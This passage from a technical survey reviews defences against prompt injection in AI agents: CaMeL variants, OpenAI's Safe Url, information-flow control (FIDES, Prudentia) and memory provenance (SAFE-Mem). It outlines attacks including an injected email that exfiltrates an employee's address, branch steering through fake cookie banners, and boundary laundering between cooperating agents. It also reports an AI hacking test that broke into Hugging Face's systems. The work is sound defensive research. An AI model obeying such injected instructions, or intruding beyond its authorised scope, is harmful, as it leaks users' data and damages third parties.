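CaMeL's privileged model has to plan without knowing what the outside text contains, which is a serious handicap for some jobs, such as fixing a bug that only a stranger's report describes. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model pass information about the outside text to the privileged model as whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but not as free text. A single number can't contain an order, but a long enough list of numbers could spell one out, so the designers also limit the length of lists.

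Three agents use this design. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. In the scheduling agent, the quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of standard time slots.

In the more elaborate bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model reads the bug report, explores the code, and passes on the bug's category and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planning agent that has seen only this information writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which may read the bug report, picks one by number. The privileged agent then tries to repair the code.

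| Agent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce the performance of the shopping and scheduling agents, probably because scores and time slots contain most of the information used in those tasks. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer repairs, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the loss of the report's explanation in ordinary language.

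The researchers tested each agent with only one fixed injection, so the zeros are weak evidence by themselves. The stronger argument is that the restricted data cannot express the attacker's instruction. The data can still be false, however. A false bug report can direct the agent to the wrong lines of code, and enough fake reviews can change the median score. Jacob and colleagues don't count such deception as prompt injection, but they acknowledge that it can make the agent less useful.

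### Guarding what leaves the system

ChatGPT's defences put fewer restrictions on what the model reads. In the March 2026 article where it compared detecting injections to detecting lies, OpenAI also explains that the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people.

One example is an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. It looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and contained several routine requests. It also included an instruction to send an employee's name and address to an outside "compliance" system, with a claim that the assistant was authorised to do so. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI does not give the number of attempts.

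OpenAI compares an assistant to a customer service worker, who will sometimes believe a dishonest customer. Employers expect this and limit the refunds a worker can give. OpenAI uses *source-sink analysis* to decide where an assistant needs such limits. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, so a defender can block it at the sink even without noticing anything wrong with the source.

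Safe Url is a mechanism designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and prompts the assistant to try another way. It also covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches in its Deep Research tool.

If Safe Url detected the employee's address being transmitted, it would not matter how convincing the email had been. But OpenAI's article does not report how often Safe Url detects such transmissions or how often users approve them anyway. Safe Url is also not designed to catch a bank payment of 51 instead of 50, because that harm does not come from leaked information.

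### False data in a correct plan

False data is especially dangerous for agents that operate a computer through its screen. When an agent calls an email tool, a policy can check the recipient, but a click has only coordinates. The same click might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for situations that might arise. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. While the plan runs, a quarantined vision model supplies the details it needs from the screen, such as whether a cookie banner is visible and where to click.

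An attacker who controls an advertisement can make it look like a cookie banner. The vision model mistakes it for a banner, the plan takes the branch for dismissing it, and the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. As a defense, they tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code, but this failed for some types of advertisement. They also tried a second vision model, which had trouble telling fake banners from real ones without interfering with normal work.

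They use this attack to distinguish two kinds of security. *Control-flow integrity* means the agent takes only planned steps, under the planned conditions. *Data-flow security* means untrusted data can't corrupt the values those steps use or the choices between branches. Separating the two models guarantees only control-flow integrity. That still prevents a large class of attacks, because the fake banner can only exploit actions already in the plan.

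The separation greatly reduces performance here. Foerster and colleagues report that their agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the same 109 tasks, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the separation, the agent's first attempt succeeded only 28% of the time.

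*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) introduces COBRA, which checks the requests that an agent's clicks send to websites. A request often identifies the operation when the click alone doesn't. Given an approved map of a site, COBRA can tell the site's operations apart. Its designers list several unsolved problems, including how to check the meaning of free text, effects hidden behind a valid request, and applications that don't use the protocols COBRA monitors.

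### When the document's instructions are the task

The two successful attacks on Randori came from the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and Randori followed it because the user had asked it to follow the file. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but also could not pay a genuine bill from a file, because a rule based only on where the text came from has to treat both files alike.

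Garby and colleagues note that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation involved the same sort of payment. CaMeL's developers don't count such attacks among the threats it covers. A user could reduce the risk by naming the recipient and taking only the amount from the file.

In another banking task, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, CaMeL's privileged model twice wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on the file's instructions, and both times the attack succeeded. The plan was fixed before the agent read the file, as CaMeL requires, but the file still determined which tools the program called. Fixing a plan in advance therefore gives little protection if its branches cover everything an attacker might want.

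These systems also trust the user's request. Microsoft found website buttons that put a company's words into the user's message, and in these systems those words would go straight to the privileged model.

### Checking the checks

CaMeL's labels are useful only if the interpreter keeps them accurate, and Garby and colleagues found that it sometimes doesn't. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and the interpreter never records that "rich" depends on the balance. If the program then sends an email only when "rich" is true, the email reveals that the balance is high without triggering the policy. The privileged model would have to write such a program, which seems unlikely unless an attacker can influence its instructions.

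CaMeL can also leak information through the loop that lets it try again after an error. The interpreter does not track what this loop reveals, because the loop runs outside it. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can disclose one bit of secret information, and repeated attempts can disclose the rest.

Garby and colleagues designed a programming language, LLMbda, to rule out this type of mistake. They proved that it has a property called *noninterference* and had a computer check the proof. Noninterference means that if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, an observer who can see only trusted values will find the same probabilities for every outcome, apart from differences in whether the program finishes. The proof covers the software that calls the model, including when that software runs code a model has written. Endorsement deliberately relaxes the rule for the data it marks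 but leaves the protection of secrets intact. The proof can't establish that the user was right to rely on a website.

A developer can also check a plan before it runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, translate CaMeL's program into a map of its possible steps, with labels for the tool each step uses and whether its inputs come from untrusted sources. A program called a model checker then tests every path through the map against a set of rules. One rule, in simplified notation, is

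AG(send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means derived from untrusted data. So the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source.

CaMeLoT can also enforce requirements on a whole plan, such as closing every support ticket that the agent opens. CaMeL's ordinary checks can't easily express such requirements, because they examine one tool call at a time and no single call breaks the rule. If a plan fails the check, the model checker returns a path through the plan that breaks the rule, and the privileged model uses it to revise the plan, for example by adding a missing approval. This happens before any tool runs, so a bad plan causes no harm and wastes little computing power.

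The map has to be simpler than the real program, particularly where the program repeats a step an unknown number of times. As a result, CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. It also can't check values known only at runtime, so CaMeL checks those.

### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group of agents that work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in October with three agents, each running CaMeL without additional policies. The user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

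The database agent retrieved the records without its privileged model reading them. The coordinating agent's quarantined model then summarised them, and the coordinating agent put the summary in a message asking a notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the attacker's order and added the email to its plan.

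Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. The text lost its label when it passed between agents, much as the supplier's account number lost its source when the agent saved it to memory. Willison had warned in 2023 that one model's output could carry an injection into the next.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for values that come from tools. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to values as they move between agents. The notification agent's privileged model would receive an instruction to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient, without seeing the content. This is close to a parameterised query for agents. Multi-CaMeL does not prevent branch steering, and it inherits the flaw in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks skipped steps.

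The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Only a few attacks got past the separate CaMeL agents, all using boundary laundering, so multi-CaMeL's measured improvement is small.

The effect on task completion was larger. On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. Many tasks failed because an agent turned out, partway through, to need a step that was missing from its plan. Sometimes an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for others, and the agent that had requested it did not detect the mismatch and continued.

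The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, had smaller average losses of 13.4 points with CaMeL and another 0.85 with multi-CaMeL. They also seemed to need the protection least, since without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% against Fable 5. But these attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 was far less resistant in the BrowseSafe++ tests, where the attacker could revise its injections.

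## Tracking where text came from and who is asking

Multi-CaMeL protects a group of agents by keeping labels attached to values as they pass from one agent to another. It uses *information-flow control*, a general method that computer scientists have studied since the 1970s to stop programs from leaking secrets or acting on unreliable data.

### Labelling, combining and checking

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a system that labels every piece of data an agent reads, gives anything the agent makes from that data a label at least as restrictive as those of its sources, and checks the labels before each tool call.

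A label usually has two parts. *Integrity* is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). *Confidentiality* is the set of people who may read the data. If an agent makes z from x and y, then

integrity(z) = U if x or y is U, and T otherwise

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose Alice asks an agent to compare her department's laptop budget, stored in an internal file, with the prices on a supplier's web page, and to email the comparison to Bob.

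| Data | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| Budget file | Trusted | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| Web page | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Comparison | Untrusted | Alice, Bob, Carol |

Suppose also that the company's policy lets the agent send data if every recipient may read it, or if everything the agent has read is trusted. Bob may read the comparison, so the agent can email it to him. If the web page contains a hidden instruction to send the budget to the supplier and the agent tries to follow it, the system blocks the email, because the supplier is not a permitted reader and the agent has read untrusted text. But if the agent had not yet opened the web page, the policy would have let it send the supplier the budget at Alice's request, because no outsider could have influenced the decision.

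Ordering the laptops is different because it commits the company's money. The policy might allow orders only while everything the agent has read is trusted, so after the agent opens the web page, the system would block an order or ask Alice to approve it.

The system makes all these decisions without recognising the hidden instruction. It can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent answers email for Alex after reading a message from Priya with unreleased sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Only Alex is allowed to read both messages, so the agent can't send Marco a reply based on them without approval.

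### What a log leaves out

Alice's comparison counts as untrusted even if the web page had no effect on what the agent wrote about the budget. Tracking what actually influenced each action would be more precise, but a log of tool calls doesn't record this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, describes an agent that retrieves a web page and later sends an email. A simple log lists both events but doesn't show whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

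A more detailed log would not solve this, because influence depends on what would have happened otherwise. An investigator could run the task again without the web page and see whether the address changes, but one rerun may not be enough if the model's answers vary. The model's explanation is weak evidence, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a note it never mentions. Wang and colleagues also found no clear evidence that the logging systems they reviewed protect records from later changes.

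Information-flow control avoids the problem by assuming that everything the model has read influences everything it writes.

### When labels spread

This assumption is safe but restrictive. After an agent reads one untrusted page, everything it writes is treated as untrusted. In *APPA* (2026), for example, new data can tighten the limits on an agent's run but never loosen them. If each tool call has an independent 10% chance of returning untrusted text, the chance that everything the agent has read is still trusted is 35% after ten calls and 12% after 20. The set of permitted readers can also only shrink. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

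*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this *label creep* in teams of agents on more than 9,000 artificial tasks. Some tool calls returned sensitive data, and the label spread to every agent that handled it, even those that only passed it on. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

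The share was lower when agents communicated directly and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. When four of 20 calls were sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points over the ideal arrangement. Adding agents lowered the share, but the number of connections to monitor could grow roughly with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread entirely. The simulation used no language models, and a call under a sensitive label is not necessarily blocked, so the results don't show how many real tasks would fail.

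Most practical systems therefore need exceptions. *Declassification* permits a specific release of secret data. Endorsement, which Randori uses for payment details, lets a system treat specific untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that slows label creep by adapting Willison's two-model design. FIDES keeps untrusted text in variables whose contents are hidden from the planning model, but leaves trusted text visible. In a list of bank transactions, the dates and amounts might be visible to the model but the subject lines hidden, because a stranger could have written an instruction there.

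A FIDES agent can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, have an isolated model extract something from it, or open it. Opening it makes the context untrusted from then on. CaMeL has to settle its plan before reading anything, but a FIDES agent can decide partway through a task that a file is worth reading, even though this will restrict its later actions.

FIDES can also limit the isolated model to answers such as yes or no, as Jacob and colleagues' agents do, and record in the label how little information such an answer can carry. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature.

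In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES but no policy checks, 21 still succeeded because the model sometimes opened the variables. With the checks, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none were real.

However, the zero was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had marked every data field that the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted. A company doesn't know where future attacks will appear.

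The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, labels and checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. On travel tasks, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent with checks. The policy there let many tools run in an untrusted context, and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks was 16 percentage points.

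Some of the failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the checks are supposed to stop payments that depend on untrusted files.

#### Approving actions or documents

A person can approve an action that the policy would otherwise block. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual comparisons are unfair to information-flow control because the unprotected agent in them acts without asking for approval. In practice, many agents ask for approval before consequential actions, and labels can show which requests are unnecessary.

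The researchers measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without any approvals. With o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but also shows the model the labels and policies, so that the model can account for them when planning.

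Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But the user then has fewer chances to notice something odd, so they would have to read the whole email carefully, including any text that is hard to see. Kolluri and colleagues did not test how well people do this. Their experiments were run on the assumption that people would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones.

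#### Trusted sources that should not be trusted

Developers can already try these methods. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in its Agent Framework in May. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support in the latter's command-line coding agent. GitHub's tools can label files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted.

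These labels would stop a known attack in which a stranger uses a public issue to get an agent to copy private data into a public comment. But the system would trust everything in a private repository, which can include text copied from the web and tickets from a malicious employee, like those in MOSAIC-Bench, or from an intruder who has taken over an employee's account.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which reviews eight systems, notes that labelling everything by hand takes a lot of work, while treating unlabelled items as untrusted by default can block legitimate work without anyone noticing.

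### Memory that keeps its source

An agent's long-term memory has to preserve labels too, or the agent can treat a supplier's claim as a confirmed fact, as in the invoice example. AuthMem-Bench showed that correct labels can prevent most such mistakes. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for assigning them, under which a stored claim keeps the authority of the channel it came through unless the user explicitly asks the agent to remember it.

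SAFE-Mem ranks claims by how much they can affect the agent's behaviour:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission.

A description only reports what a source said, while an attribute is a fact the agent may rely on. Each claim c has a kind κ(c), which a language model assigns by judging who or what would have to comply with the claim, and an authority α(c), the highest kind that its source may establish. A user's own messages can establish anything up to a permission, but a web page, email or tool result can establish only a description. If the agent extracts a claim from several sources, the claim gets the lowest authority among them. The claim's effective level is

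λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c)).

Before SAFE-Mem searches memory, a model classifies the user's request q by the kind of claim it needs, written u(q). SAFE-Mem retrieves a claim c only if its level, λ(c), is at least u(q). For anything above a description, the claim's authority must also cover the person the request concerns, so one user's preference can't be treated as another's.

In the invoice example, "the account number is X" came from an email, so it is only a description. The agent could use it to answer a question about what the email said. But if the user asked the agent to pay the supplier without giving the number, SAFE-Mem should refuse a payment to X, because X appears only in a description. The user could raise the claim's authority by asking the agent to remember it, but only to the kind of authority the request names, so asking the agent to remember a preference can't create a permission.

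#### The proof and its assumptions

Li and colleagues prove that outside text can't supply anything above a description unless the user endorses it. If every source of a claim c is outside text, each source has description authority, and only an endorsement could raise α(c) above a description. Without one, λ(c) can't exceed a description either, because it can't exceed α(c). When the request needs more than a description, λ(c) is therefore lower than u(q), and SAFE-Mem withholds the claim. The proof doesn't depend on the attacker's wording or on how many copies of the claim the attacker plants.

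SAFE-Mem assumes that the system records channels correctly and that attackers can't write to the memory directly or alter the user's messages. The website buttons that Microsoft found would defeat it, because it would treat the company's request to be remembered as the user's endorsement. The same problem arises when someone persuades a user to save a false claim.

The proof also applies only to requests that a language model classifies as needing more than a description. GPT-4o-mini classified about 9% of the requests in attack cases as needing only a description, so the proof offers no protection in those cases.

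#### Results

Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem on 2,999 attacks and 249 genuine requests to remember something. They compared it with several defences, including TMA-NM, which withholds everything derived from outside text.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TMA-NM | Attack success, SAFE-Mem | Requests remembered, no defence | Requests remembered, TMA-NM | Requests remembered, SAFE-Mem |
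|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 75.9% | 9.6% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 79.5% | 9.6% | 85.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 71.5% | 2.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 78.3% | 2.0% | 83.1% |

TMA-NM stopped slightly more attacks on three of the four models but retained almost nothing that users had asked it to keep, because those requests usually arrived with a document or web page. SAFE-Mem separates the user's sentences from the accompanying text.

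SAFE-Mem worked less well on ordinary documents that only suggested something about the user. The agents still stated the suggestion as fact in about half of these cases, compared with 54% to 65% without a defence.

The researchers also rewrote the attacks to target SAFE-Mem, for example by signing a document in the user's name. The rewrites raised the attack success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. But they followed fixed templates, which makes this an easier test than one with an attacker who revises each attempt after it fails.

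In another test, several users shared one memory of patient records, and one of them planted misleading examples in it. GPT-4o-mini then wrote code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of another user's questions, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of that code before it ran. When SAFE-Mem was tested without its rule about which users a claim has authority over, 44.4% of the attacks ran.

### The same file from a defender and an attacker

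All these systems trust the user. They can verify that a request came from the user's channel, but not who the user is or what they want to do with the answer. This matters most when a legitimate request looks dangerous.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests.

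A defender might submit a malicious program to find out what it did, while an attacker might submit the same program to find out why it failed. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, points out that a filter may be unable to tell the two requests apart. The wording sometimes helps, since a request to improve the program is more suspicious than a request to explain it, but an attacker can also benefit from an explanation.

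Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers. Forlini (2026) reported on the episode for Fortune in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The company doesn't name the commercial models or say how many requests they blocked, so the case shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

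### Verified access

A *verified-access programme* lifts some restrictions for people or organisations that prove who they are and why they need access. For example, a security team might be allowed to analyse malicious code, or a biology laboratory to ask about a pathogen it is licensed to study.

Verification supplies context that the request lacks. Suppose 900 defenders and 100 attackers submit the same malicious program, and helping an attacker does 100 times as much harm as turning away a defender. Without verification, the provider does less harm by blocking everyone than by serving everyone, though this turns away all 900 defenders. Now suppose 600 of the defenders and three of the attackers pass verification. If the provider serves only verified users, it turns away 300 defenders and helps three attackers, which does as much harm as turning away another 300 defenders. The total harm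 is equivalent to turning away 600 defenders, compared with 900 without verification.

This advantage would disappear if six attackers got in, because the programme would then do as much harm as blocking everyone, and with seven it would do more. An attacker could bypass the identity check by stealing a verified user's account. The system that broke into Hugging Face collected credentials as it went, so an intruder at a security company might well find a login for a less restricted model. Requiring a physical security key and watching for unusual use would reduce this risk, but an intruder who controls an employee's computer may be able to use a session that is already open.

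The calculation is much less favourable for the most dangerous biology. If helping one attacker were a million times as harmful as turning away one researcher, a single stolen account could outweigh the benefit to hundreds of thousands of legitimate users. A programme could still reduce mistaken refusals of ordinary laboratory questions while blocking weapons instructions for everyone.

Verification also puts users' privacy at risk. A provider that knows a user's name, employer and project can link that user to sensitive questions, such as how to repair a flaw that the user's company has not yet disclosed. Anyone who stole these records could see who was investigating what. Independent researchers and small organisations may also find it harder than large companies to prove that they need access, although some of them do the same work.

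Defenders also need to get approval before an emergency. Hugging Face advises them to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own computers. Verified access to a commercial model could remove the block on analysis, but defenders would still have to send their logs, and any credentials in them, to the provider. Running an open model avoids this, though attackers can run the same model.

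Even a reliable identity check doesn't show that a use is safe. Hugging Face did not initially know which model the intruder had used. According to Siddik, who treats the companies' accounts as preliminary, the intrusion came from OpenAI's test of its models' hacking abilities, which ran without the filters OpenAI uses in production. The testers had a legitimate reason to remove the filters, but the test still reached Hugging Face's systems.

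Provenance labels and identity checks also don't reveal an authorised user's harmful purpose. The hospital manager is who they claim to be and may read the rota, the expense claims and the list of job titles. An information-flow system would correctly mark the manager's requests as trusted and the manager as a permitted reader of all three lists. The manager could still use those lists to identify the anonymous source.
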